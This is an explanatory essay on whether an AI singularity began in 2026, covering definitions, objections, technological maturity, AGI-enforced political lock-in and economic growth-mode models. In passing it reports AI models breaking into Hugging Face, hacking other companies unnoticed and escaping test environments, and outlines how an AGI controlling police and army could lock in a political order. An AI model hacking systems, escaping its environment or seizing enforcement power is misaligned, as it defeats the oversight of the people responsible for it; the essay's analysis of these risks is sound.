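The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson made a more careful case in September 2026, which Tabarrok (2026) quotes at length in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*. Aaronson thinks the singularity has started but is "wildly unevenly distributed". He still unloads the dishwasher, but he does not expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem again. By that month, AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and dozens of other open problems in mathematics.

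As a test, Aaronson asks whether he would have agreed in 2006, if shown the news of those few weeks, that it looked like the beginning of an AI singularity. He answers "yes, absolutely", and adds that this is enough and that nobody may change the standard afterwards.

The test has an advantage, because people tend to stop counting an ability as a sign of intelligence once a machine has it. In his old blog post *The Singularity Is Far*, a response to Kurzweil's book, Aaronson thought it possible that people would build superintelligent AI within a century, but less likely than many assumed. The news has also become more striking since September. *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026) lists the announcements of a single week in November. A mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and Anthropic and OpenAI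 posted rival proofs of a 47-year-old conjecture in complexity theory five hours apart. A historian used an OpenAI model to identify the likely artist of an anonymous sketchbook from 1808 in 22 minutes.

But people in the past can misjudge what an achievement implies. In 1979, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. If he had heard then that Deep Blue would beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, the news would have looked like the arrival of a thinking machine. Yet Deep Blue could do nothing but play chess. Today's AI models are far more general, so the same mistake is less likely now, but their generality is evidence from outside the test.

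Whether something has begun can also depend on what happens next. Someone in 1949 who was told about the 1969 Moon landing would have thought it was the beginning of the settlement of space. They would have understood the event but been wrong about what it began, because no settlements followed. If the singularity is a process that leads to superintelligence or runaway growth, the facts of 2026 alone cannot establish that it has begun. Aaronson's test supports a claim about the present that is very hard to deny, which is that AI has reached a level he would once have considered astonishing.

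The answer also depends on whose idea of the singularity we use. A reader of Kurzweil in 2006 might have looked for computers connected to brains, while a reader of Vinge might have asked whether people could still understand events.

Aaronson's remark about uneven distribution raises another problem. If the singularity can start in mathematics before it reaches household chores, the term describes separate fields rather than the whole world. That makes it easier to check, since we can ask whether people are still needed in each field. But computers have played chess far better than people for many years, and few people would call that a singularity in chess. A field presumably counts only if progress there spreads to other fields or speeds up AI research.

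### The objections

Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*, reject the July claim. They attribute to Vinge a precise definition of the singularity, in which machines repeatedly improve themselves and exceed human intelligence, and they think that today's systems do neither.

Riemer and Peter's first argument is about how language models work. A model's *weights*, the numbers that store what it has learned, are fixed by the time people use it. The model that broke into Hugging Face, for example, learned nothing from the attack. A more intelligent model requires another training run, which people have to start and supply with data and chips. Riemer and Peter accept that AI systems write code and generate training data for this work, but say that people always start the process.

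This assumes that a self-improving system has to change itself. In Good's argument, each machine designs a better successor and does not need to alter its own weights. An experiment from 2025 falls between the two cases. *Past the event horizon?* (Kahn, 2025) describes the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program built by the AI researcher Jeff Clune and the company Sakana AI. The program examined logs of its own performance on coding tasks, rewrote part of its own code, took the test again and repeated the process. After 80 rounds, its score on a common coding benchmark had risen from 20 to 50 per cent. It improved by changing the code around its language model, which stayed the same throughout, and many of the improvements still worked when the researchers substituted a different model.

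Riemer and Peter are more convincing when they point out that people still start and direct the process. But this is a matter of degree, and the Anthropic figures on research done with only high-level supervision suggest that the degree is changing. Bostrom, who is much more concerned about superintelligence than they are, sees the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, according to The Week. He agrees with them that current systems do not keep learning, and compares these systems to a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

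The second argument is that there is "no single ladder" that both humans and machines climb. AI drafts contracts better than nearly everyone, yet fails at some things any child can do, so asking which is more intelligent "does not compute". This is a good reason to distrust a single score for intelligence. But if machines became better than people at every task, they would rank higher under any scoring system, just as an athlete who wins every event in a decathlon would. Riemer and Peter are right that machines have not done this. Their argument also undermines their own definition, because if it makes no sense to ask whether machines exceed human intelligence, then half of what they call the precise meaning of "singularity" makes no sense either, and Altman's claim is unclear rather than false.

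Brian Jackson, a director at the research firm Info-Tech, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the singularity would require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself. The models that attacked Hugging Face were trying to complete a task people had given them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down. This matters for safety, but neither Good's nor Vinge's argument depends on machines choosing their own goals. A machine following an instruction to design a better machine could start Good's explosion.

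The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complains that none of the executives who announce the singularity "has actually defined what they mean", and he thinks it has not arrived "no matter how you slice it". He points out that companies which boasted of replacing workers with AI have quietly rehired people, that there is no age of abundance, and that people can still switch the systems off. These are fair replies to someone who uses "singularity" to mean mass automation, abundance or loss of control, but they do not refute Altman's gentler version, in which AI has started to speed up its own development while ordinary life continues.

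Matteo Wong, a journalist at *The Atlantic*, argues that Altman has redefined the term. His objection does not come from doubt that AI is changing fast and dangerously. NextDraft's *The Writing is Through the Wall* quotes another of his articles, "It May Be Time to Panic About AI", on how models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta hacked into other companies before anyone noticed.

Whether the charge is fair depends on which earlier meaning Altman is supposed to have abandoned. Kurzweil had already defined the Singularity as a period in which growth stays finite, so the idea of gradual change did not start with Altman. But Kurzweil also required human life to be transformed irreversibly, and Vinge required people to discard their models of the world. A singularity that can arrive while most people's lives seem normal meets a much weaker standard than either. People who have the older meanings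 in mind will take "we are in the singularity" as a much bigger claim than the facts of 2026 support.

### What the two sides agree on

The people who say the singularity has begun and those who deny it could agree on most of the facts about AI in late 2026:

- AI systems have proved theorems that defeated mathematicians for decades, and they do many kinds of office work better than most people.
- The same systems fail at some tasks that people find easy.
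- AI does a growing share of AI research, but people still decide when to train a new model and for what purpose.
- Models do not update their weights from experience while people use them.
- Some models have broken out of their test environments, and their developers could still shut them down.
- Much of daily life goes on as before.

Riemer and Peter wrote before the mathematical results of the autumn, but nothing in their argument depends on AI being bad at mathematics.

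Given these facts, part of the dispute is about words. Altman counts AI that helps human researchers as an early form of self-improvement, and Riemer and Peter do not. They could agree on everything that happens at OpenAI and still disagree about this. Whether one kind of mind can be more intelligent than another is a conceptual question, and more benchmark results are unlikely to settle it while machines are better at some tasks and worse at others.

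In practice, the most important disagreement is about the future. Two weeks after Altman's July statement, Booth (2026) reported in *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* that the people building AI fear that progress "will soon accelerate violently". For them, the part of the process that would deserve to be called the singularity was still ahead. Marcus doubts that our descendants will pick out any single moment as the singularity, and thinks that if there is one, it will not come this decade. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to match the best human researchers in 2027. Whatever people call the result, at least one of these forecasts will look badly wrong within a few years.

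### Vague boundaries and clear cases

Someone who thinks the singularity has begun might find this too strict. Adults exist even though nobody can name the day a child becomes one. Recessions also have uncertain boundaries, and economists may need a long time to identify them. The committee that dates American recessions for the National Bureau of Economic Research announced in December 2008 that one had begun a year earlier. If the singularity is a state with a vague boundary, we could already be in it without being able to say when it began.

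This is a good answer to anyone who objects only that Altman gave no starting date. But people can use "adult" and "recession" despite their vague boundaries because they agree on clear cases, such as that a forty-year-old is an adult and a five-year-old is not, or that the American economy was in recession in January 2009 but not in 2017. People who disagree about whether a nineteen-year-old is an adult also agree on what would make the case clearer, such as a few more years or a steady job.

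Nearly everyone in this debate would count 1990 as a clear case of a world without a singularity. Nobody has lived through a clear case of a world with one, so we have to imagine it. Suppose machines outperform people at everything and design their successors without help, the economy doubles every month, and nobody can guess what the next week will bring. Almost every author in this debate would call that a singularity. It is harder to say whether a world qualifies when only some of these things are true.

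If a company built a machine far more intelligent than any person but kept it locked in a laboratory, where it had no effect on the outside world, Vinge's essential condition would be met but economic growth would not change. If instead AI did all research and the economy grew by 30 per cent a year, while people understood each change and remained in charge, an economist could call the growth explosive, but people would not have reached a point beyond which they could not predict what would happen.

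Each of these cases fully satisfies one definition and clearly fails another, so unlike with the nineteen-year-old, a more precise boundary for either definition would not resolve the conflict. Philosophers would call "singularity" *ambiguous* and not merely *vague*, because it has several meanings, each of which may also have an uncertain boundary. The world of late 2026 is another mixed case, since machines outdo mathematicians but people still unload dishwashers.

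The comparison with adulthood therefore works for each meaning of "singularity" separately. If the word means that AI speeds up AI research, the boundary is uncertain but there are clear cases on both sides, so a claim that the singularity has begun in this sense can be true. The comparison does not help when someone uses the word without specifying a meaning, because it cannot determine which meaning applies.

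### What would settle each version

In *What the Singularity Actually Means*, Miessler suggests asking whether a speaker means human-level AI, superintelligence or the prediction horizon. The claims of 2026 fall into a few more categories than these three, and testing each one would require different measurements.

| What "it has begun" might mean | What would settle it | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
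| AI speeds up AI research | The pace of research with AI's help, compared with the pace without it | Probably true, at least at Anthropic |
| AI improves itself without people | The share of research that AI completes with nobody directing it, including decisions about what to train | Not true, though people supervise less closely than before |
| Machines surpass people | A comparison with the best people on a broad set of tasks chosen in advance | True for some tasks and false for others |
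| People can no longer predict what comes next | The accuracy of forecasts made before and after a stated date | Unclear |
| People have lost control | Whether developers can reliably stop and redirect their most capable systems | Not true in general, despite some escapes |
| The news looks like what people once expected | Predictions that people wrote down twenty years ago | True for Aaronson |

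The first row is most easily confused with the second. If AI doubles the pace of research but people still do an essential part of it, the process stops when they stop. An experimenter could in principle measure both by having some research teams work without AI and others leave the decisions to it, but companies are unlikely to slow down their best researchers for long to run this experiment.

The row on control needs particular care because one successful shutdown does not show that the next will succeed. The technology executive Robert Szczerba, also quoted in The Week, advises companies to ask what their systems can do without supervision and what evidence would show autonomy growing faster than their controls. Companies can answer both questions without deciding whether the singularity has begun.

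The table omits economic growth because Altman's version of the singularity may not show up in growth figures. He told his interviewers in December that AI will make goods so cheap that "GDP may go down" while people's lives improve a great deal. Slow growth would therefore not be evidence against his version, though it would be evidence against an economic singularity. Researchers would have to test his version by measuring the improvement more directly, for example by tracking how many diseases become curable, how long people live and how many hours they need to work for the things they want.

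## Technological maturity: an end state that can be defined

Everyone who announced the singularity in 2026 was describing a change under way. It may be easier to say something definite about the world after such a change has stopped. Sandberg's "maximally advanced state" was one attempt. Bostrom later defined a similar idea in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), which calls a civilisation technologically mature if its economic productivity and control over nature are "close to the maximum that could feasibly be achieved".

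This definition describes a state because it compares what a civilisation can do at a given time with the most that physics and resources allow, regardless of how or how fast the civilisation got there. The state can also last, because a civilisation with almost nothing left to invent will not leave it through further invention. A war might still end it by destroying the civilisation's capabilities.

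Other writers define maturity by knowledge. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill of Forethought, describes a society that "has discovered essentially everything it could discover". A society would probably reach this point before maturity in Bostrom's sense, since it might know how to surround a star with solar panels long before it had the means to do it.

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) assumes that people reach technological maturity safely and govern it well, and asks what they would do all day. Human labour would be obsolete and human nature "entirely malleable". Hammerton's (2024) review mentions two of the book's examples: tiny robots that exercise people's bodies while they sleep, and AI that edits new skills into their brains.

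Technological maturity is a limit on what is feasible, so it does not require omnipotence. Even at maturity, people could not have everything they wanted. In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom points out that two billionaires cannot both own the world's biggest yacht, however rich the world becomes. Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), likewise treats first place in a contest as something no technology can give to everyone.

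### Why growth has to end

If technology could improve for ever, no civilisation would ever be mature. Holden Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On* (2021), argues that economic growth, at least, must end. He adapts a calculation from Overcoming Bias:

1. An economy that grows by 2 per cent a year doubles about every 35 years.
2. After 8,200 years it is 1.02^8200, or about 3 × 10⁷⁰, times its present size.
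3. The highest estimate Karnofsky found for the mass of our galaxy is 4.5 × 10¹² suns. If all of it were hydrogen, the lightest element, that would be 5.4 × 10⁶⁹ atoms.
4. Nobody could travel beyond the galaxy in 8,200 years without going faster than light.
5. Each atom would therefore have to support about six economies the size of today's whole world economy.

The same method gives a time limit for any growth rate.

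| Growth | Doubling time | Time until there is one of today's world economies per atom |
|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 70 years | 16,100 years |
| 2% a year | 35 years | 8,100 years |
| 30% a year | 2.6 years | 610 years |
| 100% a year | 1 year | 230 years |
| Doubling every month | 1 month | 19 years |

Every row involves the same 232 doublings, and faster growth only completes them sooner. Better estimates of the galaxy's mass would change the number very little, since even a million times as many atoms would allow only 20 more doublings. Those would take 700 years at 2 per cent annual growth, and less than two years if the economy doubled every month.

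The limits in the table are generous. A spacecraft could travel at most 19 light-years in the 19 years of the bottom row, enough to reach only the nearest stars. The sun contains about 10⁵⁷ atoms, so an economy confined to its neighbourhood would reach one world economy per atom of the sun after about 190 doublings, or 16 years.

Settling more of space would not sustain a steady percentage growth rate either. If a civilisation spreads in all directions at a constant speed, the volume it occupies after t years is proportional to t³, which grows at a rate of 3/t. That is 2 per cent a year after 150 years and 0.3 per cent after 1,000. A mature civilisation could therefore keep getting richer by spreading through space, but its percentage growth rate would keep falling.

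### Whether value needs atoms

One objection is that economic value does not depend on the amount of material used. A good novel need not use more paper than a bad one, so people might keep making more valuable things from the same atoms.

In a follow-up, *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, Karnofsky concedes that a single experience could satisfy the arithmetic if someone paid 10⁸⁵ dollars for it. That is about 10⁷¹ times what the world now produces in a year, for something that happens to one human body of about 10²⁸ atoms. He then considers what valuing an experience that much would mean. Someone who valued their own life at one year of world output and didn't mind risk would accept almost certain death for a 1 in 10⁷¹ chance of the experience. If there were one such person for every atom in the galaxy and all of them took the gamble, probably none would win.

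He also supposes that the best second of your life is worth as much as everything the world produces in a year, and imagines a year made up entirely of such seconds. If every atom in the galaxy were a person having that year, the total would be about 3 × 10⁷⁷ times today's economy. At 2 per cent growth a year, the economy would reach that size in about 9,000 years. (Karnofsky says 9,150 because he puts ten times too many seconds in a year, which moves the date by little more than a century.) Another 1,200 years of growth would require each of these people to have a year 20 billion times better than that.

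Karnofsky admits this is not a proof, and says only that he believes "the limits are somewhere". His argument is persuasive if, as he assumes, 2 per cent growth means that people get 2 per cent more of whatever they value each year. But statisticians calculate growth from prices and quantities, and measured output might keep rising as people pay for ever finer improvements.

Bostrom's definition combines economic productivity with control over nature. The objection casts doubt on a maximum for productivity, but not on the physical limits. However much people would pay, no spacecraft will outrun light and no engine will turn all its heat into work. A maximum for physical capabilities is therefore better supported than one for economic value, and the definition would lose little by leaving productivity out.

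### What maturity leaves open

Maturity specifies what a civilisation can do, but not who controls those capabilities or what they use them for. One mature world might contain billions of people living as Bostrom imagines in *Deep Utopia*. Another might have a dictator whose citizens never rebel. MacAskill thinks such a dictator would not need to spy on them, since whoever designs new minds can choose what those minds want. A third might contain no people. MacAskill thinks that if AI killed everyone, it would probably go on building a growing civilisation of its own.

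Bostrom allowed for this in 2013, when he used maturity to describe how a future can go wrong without assuming that reaching it makes a future good. His list of existential catastrophes, which destroy humanity's long-term potential, includes "permanent stagnation", in which people survive but never reach maturity, and "flawed realisation", in which they reach it in a way that is dismally and irreparably bad.

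Art, friendships and fashion could keep changing after technology reached its end state. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of *Deep Utopia* quotes a passage about a state "from which further growth and development was not possible". Bostrom compares life there to a kaleidoscope, whose patterns keep changing although its rules stay the same.

### Who decides, and for how long

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, had already introduced a term for the political side. A *singleton* is a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and effectively control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. A world government on Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach.

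Whether a singleton exists at a given time is a fact about the world, but people living under one might not know it. Bostrom imagines a superintelligent machine that enforces a few background conditions, such as security, and is otherwise almost undetectable in daily life. The term also covers very different arrangements, including a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, and a moral code that everyone follows and enforces without a government. They share the ability to solve global coordination problems, such as arms races.

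A singleton and technological maturity could each exist without the other. A world government could form with today's technology, and several mature powers might coexist if defence were much easier than attack. Bostrom thinks a singleton will more likely than not form eventually, and that it "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance and mind control let it stop every internal challenge.

Recent work on *lock-in* tries to explain how a political order could last that long. MacAskill summarises a method from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. It relies on AGI, meaning AI about as capable as people at most intellectual work. Suppose a dominant world power wants to preserve a constitution indefinitely:

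- It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to make enforcing it a goal.
- It gives this AGI control of the army and police, or builds military and police AI systems that obey the constitution and defer to the AGI in disputes.
- It stores copies of the AGI in several places, so that no accident can destroy them all.
- It regularly reloads the original and has it check whether later versions have drifted.

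MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution. Technological maturity would make the arrangement more secure, because no new invention could disrupt it.

History seems to count against this, since no political order has lasted forever. MacAskill replies that a ball rolling over hills and valleys also keeps changing direction until it settles at the bottom of a valley. The comparison shows that past upheaval does not guarantee future upheaval. But the ball settles because of friction, and the dispute is over whether anything similar would act on societies. AGI that enforces a constitution is a serious candidate for this stabilizing role, though nobody has tested it. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in*, Karnofsky calls his own main treatment of such stability "pretty hand-wavy".

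Lock-in is also hard to define as a state. MacAskill objects that defining it as a state nobody can leave excludes societies whose rulers could change them but never will. If it means any state likely to persist, the definition depends on how much can change before we say the state has ended. For example, a society might be stuck in an endless cycle of booms and busts without ever staying the same for long.

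MacAskill prefers the definition in *AGI and Lock-in*, which says that a feature of the world becomes locked in when uncertainty about how it will eventually turn out falls significantly. Values are locked in globally when all powerful actors hold values from a much narrower range than before and are very unlikely to leave that range. This definition handles the cycles, but it makes lock-in a change in what people can predict. That is the reverse of Vinge's singularity, because forecasters can suddenly predict further ahead. It has a similar weakness, though, since the date of lock-in can depend on whose uncertainty we measure. MacAskill accepts that the definition sets no sharp threshold.

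The survey *What is lock-in* describes an earlier definition by Riedel that comes closer to specifying a state. Under this definition, values are locked in if an AGI singleton exists and its values do not change over time. The definition identifies who decides and what stays constant, but not what the values are.

| Term | What it specifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Technological maturity | What a civilisation can do | Who decides, what they value and whether people survive |
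| Singleton | That one agency has the final say | What kind of agency, with what values and technology |
| Global value lock-in | That powerful actors' values will stay within a narrow range | Which values, and how many actors |

In January 2026, MacAskill also proposed a target that depends on none of these, "viatopia", which Forethought defines as an intermediate state of society "on track for a near-best future, whatever that might look like". Recognising it would require people to know where their society was heading, which is harder than measuring what it can do.

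### Fast and slow routes to the same ceiling

Defining the singularity as the arrival of technological maturity would give the word a definite meaning, but not one that most people who use it would recognise.

Maturity does not require rapid change. An economy that doubles every month and one that grows by 2 per cent a year could reach the same ceiling thousands of years apart. Bostrom told Clearer Thinking that people could probably get most, or almost all, of the same capabilities without advanced AI. Given unlimited time, they could write a separate program for every intellectual task. He thinks AI is a far easier and more realistic route, but a world could also mature by the slow route, without an intelligence explosion or any year too strange for people to follow.

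Rapid change does not guarantee maturity either. AI might reach its own limit well below what physics allows. Karnofsky shows that growth cannot continue, but he lists stagnation and collapse as possible outcomes alongside an explosion. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* adds that those in power could ban technological development. If they also had an AGI to enforce the ban, an intelligence explosion could end in a world that stayed far below the physical limits indefinitely.

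The speed at which a world reaches technological maturity might still leave traces. Strawberries end up equally cold whether they freeze quickly or slowly, but those that freeze slowly turn mushy when they thaw, because large ice crystals have broken their cells. Similarly, a very fast rise to maturity might leave one company or country in charge, whereas a slow rise would give others time to catch up. The order of inventions matters too. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* assumes that maturity itself would be safe and stable but that some routes to it are dangerous, as when people discover a weapon before the defence against it. A historian in a mature world could use such traces to work out how it got there, but couldn't tell from its level of technology alone.

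A better proposal would define the singularity as a passage to maturity, for instance from the capabilities of 2026 to nearly the maximum within fifty years. This definition includes the speed people usually have in mind, and it has a beginning and an end. But it describes a process between two states, and nobody could confirm that the process had happened until it was over. On this definition, the executives who said in 2026 that the singularity had begun were forecasting where technology would be by 2076.

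### Whether anyone could recognise the maximum

Some kinds of discovery may have no end. Mathematicians can always state new theorems, so no civilisation will ever have proved them all. According to Astral Codex Ten, Bostrom is unsure whether people who lived for a billion years would run out of possible art. Technology could still have a limit, because an endless supply of theorems need not bring an endless supply of new abilities. But MacAskill's "everything it could discover" has to refer to discoveries that make a practical difference.

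Different capabilities also need the same resources. A civilisation that turns all its matter into computers cannot use that matter for telescopes, so no single arrangement is best for every purpose. Maturity therefore has to mean that a civilisation could come close to the limit for whichever purpose it chose.

Engineers already know how close a few technologies are to their theoretical limits. In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon proved that there is a maximum rate at which information can be sent reliably over a noisy channel of a given power. By 2001, researchers had designed codes that in simulations needed only about 1 per cent more power than the theoretical minimum. People can recognise near-maturity in this narrow field because Shannon's theorem sets the limit.

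Nobody has a theorem of this kind for medicine, or for technology as a whole. In 1894 the physicist Albert Michelson thought that scientists had probably established most of the underlying principles of physics. Within about a decade, physicists had discovered X-rays, the quantum and relativity. Some discoveries might also be out of reach in practice. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of discoveries that would require a particle accelerator the size of the Milky Way. People who had gone a thousand years without an important invention would know that their technology had stopped changing, but they might not know whether they had reached the limit of what is possible or run out of ideas.

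## Describing rapid change without a singularity: growth modes, rates and adoption

Technological maturity describes the world only after rapid change has ended. Several writers have tried to describe the change itself without assuming that anything becomes infinite or unknowable. They measure how fast the economy grows, how long a given amount of progress takes, or how quickly people start to use new technology. Some still use the word "singularity", but statisticians or historians could check most of their descriptions.

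### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson sees economic history as a short series of *growth modes*, long periods in which the world economy doubles at a roughly steady rate. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998), which he revised in 2000, he fitted these modes to 54 estimates of world output that go back two million years. Most of the estimates come from the economic historian Brad DeLong, who worked out early output from population estimates, so for most of that span the data reflect population growth. Open Philanthropy credits Hanson as the first to study output over so long a period, and notes that scholars have only rough ideas of how many people lived in 5000 BCE.

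Hanson's preferred model has three economic modes. He lists the growth of animal brains before them for comparison.

| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Doublings | Faster than the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BCE | About 16 | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | 8.9 | About 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 7.6 | About 250 times |
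| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | More than 9.2 | About 140 times |

The model allows one mode to replace another quickly or slowly. If x and y are the outputs of the old and new modes, total output is

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a).

With a = 1, the two outputs add up. The higher a is, the sharper the switch. The best fit has a = 2.4 for farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, and a = 0.094 for industry, which also made farming more productive. The industrial switch is so gradual that the new mode does not overtake the old one until 2020.

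During a switch between growth modes, the growth rate is a weighted average of the old rate and the new one, so growth can speed up more than a hundredfold while remaining finite in every year. The model's average error in fitting the data is 1.7 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004.

The date of a switch is less definite, because it depends on the formula. When Hanson added four exponentials instead, the average error was 1.8 per cent, almost as good. In that version the modern mode doubles output every 15 years and took over in 1903. An extra mode with a doubling time of 58 years, which Hanson found hard to interpret, fills the gap from 1730 to 1903. Two models that fit about equally well therefore date the arrival of the industrial economy more than a century apart.

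### The forecast of a two-week doubling time

If the next change resembled the earlier ones, the preferred model implies that the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. At 2.3 weeks, output would grow nearly seven-million-fold in a year. In Hanson's illustration, the growth rate in 2041 is 6 per cent higher than usual, so a rate of 4 per cent, for example, would become 4.24 per cent. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. Few people who predict a singularity expect growth this extreme, yet output is finite on every date.

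Such a mode could not last long. It would complete Karnofsky's 232 doublings in about ten years, and the economy would then equal one of today's world economies for every atom in the galaxy.

The evidence for the forecast is thin, and Hanson writes in his abstract only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century. The forecast rests on three past changes, and only two were from one kind of economy to another. The third was from the evolution of animal brains to early humans, and brain evolution is not obviously economic growth. The model with four exponentials gives a much wider range for the next doubling time, from under three weeks to four years.

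Hanson checked how well his method would have worked in 1900. With only the data up to that year, the four exponentials predicted 35-fold growth in output by 2000, and the actual growth was 37-fold. The preferred model predicted only 22-fold growth and put the industrial switch in 2060 instead of 2020, but it estimated almost the same doubling time for the new mode, 6.4 years.

But the world economy has never doubled in six years. The formula puts growth in 2020 halfway between the farming and industrial rates, at about 5.7 per cent a year, but actual growth in the 2010s was between 3 and 4 per cent. This shortfall counts against the two-week forecast, which comes from dividing a rate that nobody has observed. Hanson's dates for the next switch are weaker still, ranging from 1976 to 2120 depending on which earlier mode he used and how he counted its doublings.

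Hanson published a popular version, *Economics Of The Singularity*, in IEEE Spectrum in 2008. In it, he predicted that an economy doubling every 15 years would speed up by a factor of 60 to 250 and double in "somewhere from a week to a month". Dividing 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months. Dividing the earlier model's doubling time of 6.3 years by the same factors gives roughly the range he stated.

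In the same article, Hanson explained why so few inventions start a new mode. An improvement in one part of the economy soon brings diminishing returns. Wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so he thought the most likely cause of a new mode was a machine that could replace people, perhaps a computer copy of a human brain. Companies could make these machines far faster than parents can raise children. But any essential task that the machines could not do would become a bottleneck.

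Hanson calls each past switch a "singularity", meaning an overwhelming departure from earlier trends. Such a switch is a process with a beginning and an end, and growth statistics could confirm another one. Output growth would have to speed up by a factor of at least 60, and output would then have to keep doubling at the new rate. If the switch were as gradual as the industrial one, he expected the economy to double annually within three years of growth noticeably departing from normal. Once the economy was doubling every two weeks, statisticians would need new methods, because each quarterly figure would cover about six doublings.

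Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2* objects that a series of equal jumps leads to a mathematical singularity. Suppose each mode lasts ten doublings and is a hundred times faster than the one before. If the current mode takes 150 years, the next takes 18 months and the one after that less than a week. All the later modes, however many there are, end within two years of the end of the current one. This is Ord's Zeno condition, with growth modes in place of generations of AI.

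The objection does not affect Hanson's forecast of one more growth mode, and he had already called an infinite series of them unreasonable. The Foresight essay proposes instead that each jump in the growth rate is smaller than the last. The rate rose by a factor of 250 with farming and 60 with industry, so the next factor might be 15, which would make the economy double every year. That is easier to believe than a two-week doubling time, but almost any rule can fit two past values, and the essay calls its estimate "a shot in the dark".

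### The singularity as history

The statistician Cosma Shalizi thinks that people are looking for the singularity in the wrong century. *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (Shalizi, 2010) argues that it was the industrial revolution, or the long nineteenth century, and that "It was over by the close of 1918." (In relativity, our past light-cone contains every event that could already have affected us.)

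Shalizi lists what people expect of a singularity and argues that all of it has already happened. Technology grew exponentially, and even geniuses failed to forecast it. Society, ecology and the way people thought all changed profoundly. Railways and telegraphs are obvious examples of what he calls the annihilation of the old constraints of space and time. Markets and modern bureaucracies were vast, inhuman systems for processing information that kept expanding and treated people with indifference.

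He introduces this as a "semi-crank pet notion", but it is a useful check on other definitions. In Hanson's model with four exponentials, the world economy doubled every 58 years between 1730 and 1903, or only 1.2 per cent growth a year. If that period was a singularity, people can live through one while the economy grows at a rate that would be considered low today.

The main thing missing from Shalizi's list is a mind more intelligent than a human being, which Vinge considered essential. Shalizi describes markets and bureaucracies as constantly calculating but not intelligent the way people are. So someone can accept everything he writes about the nineteenth century and still expect Vinge's singularity this century.

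Shalizi's end date of 1918 is also open to dispute. DeLong, whose data Hanson used, took up Shalizi's idea but divided modern history into one stage from 1750 to 1870, which opened up the possibilities, and another from 1870 to 2010, which set the patterns of modern life. Historians could compare the changes in work, travel and family life before 1918 with those after it. If the later changes were just as large, Shalizi's end date would be wrong, but he might still have identified the right revolution.

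### More's surges

At the 1998 symposium, Max More predicted a surge instead of a singularity. He developed the idea in *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (More and Kurzweil, 2002), where he described a rapid passage to a "posthuman" condition, in which people no longer age and are far more intelligent. This would not require the rate of change to come anywhere near infinity. People could reach this condition at different times and in stages, and he thought very long lives would probably come before superintelligence.

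*Singularity and Surge Scenarios* (More, 2009) sorts futures into five levels of change, from lowest to highest: regression, stagnation, steady progress, surges and singularities. In a surge, technology grows exponentially for a time, may slow down and then speeds up again. A singularity requires growth faster than exponential, or the sudden arrival of superintelligence. In 2002, More had still counted such a surge as one kind of singularity.

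He also objected that the singularity was "a little bit too 'singular'", because it assumed that all technologies would take off together at the same pace. As 33rd Square's *Max More On Transhumanism And The Singularity* (2012) reports, he instead expected "a series of surges" that would each eventually tail off. This allows different fields to change at different times, so AI could transform mathematics before it changes plumbing.

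The idea's weakness is that More does not specify how fast growth must be to count as a surge. The growth of almost any successful technology speeds up and then slows down, as a logistic curve does. To test his account, researchers would have to choose a measure for each field in advance, such as the cost of sequencing a genome or the number of theorems proved, and record when its growth sped up and slowed. If most fields took off within a year or two of one another and showed no sign of slowing, More would be wrong.

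Max More expected surges to be slower than technologists thought because of how people respond to technology. He lists obstacles such as slow adoption, organisational habits, money already spent on older equipment, activist opposition and regulation, and gives nuclear power in the United States as an example. He had earlier pointed out that companies used computers for decades before productivity clearly rose in the mid-1990s, once they had changed how they worked.

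### Christiano's test

Growth rates can also distinguish a gradual transformation from a sudden one. In his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds", the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. This is slow only in a relative sense, because doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, while an economy growing at 3 per cent a year takes 23 years to double.

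AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applied the same ratio to the whole record of world output to test whether every doubling in n years had followed an earlier one that took no more than 4n years. The rule failed clearly only once, between 4000 and 3000 BCE, when output doubled in a thousand years although it had never before doubled within four thousand. It probably also failed between 10,000 and 4000 BCE, around the beginning of farming, though the records are sparse. The industrial revolution counts as slow by this test. These findings agree with Hanson's estimate that farming arrived more abruptly than industry.

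The test needs only annual figures for world output, but it can remain undecided for a long time. Even after a four-year doubling, people would learn the order of the two events only when a one-year doubling began, which might never happen. The test also would not work in every future. Yudkowsky objected that he did not expect growth to pass through 3,000 per cent a year, as Christiano's description of a fast takeoff implied. In his main scenario, the economy grows by 5 per cent a year and then "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". The test could not detect this most sudden kind of takeoff, because no economy would be left to double.

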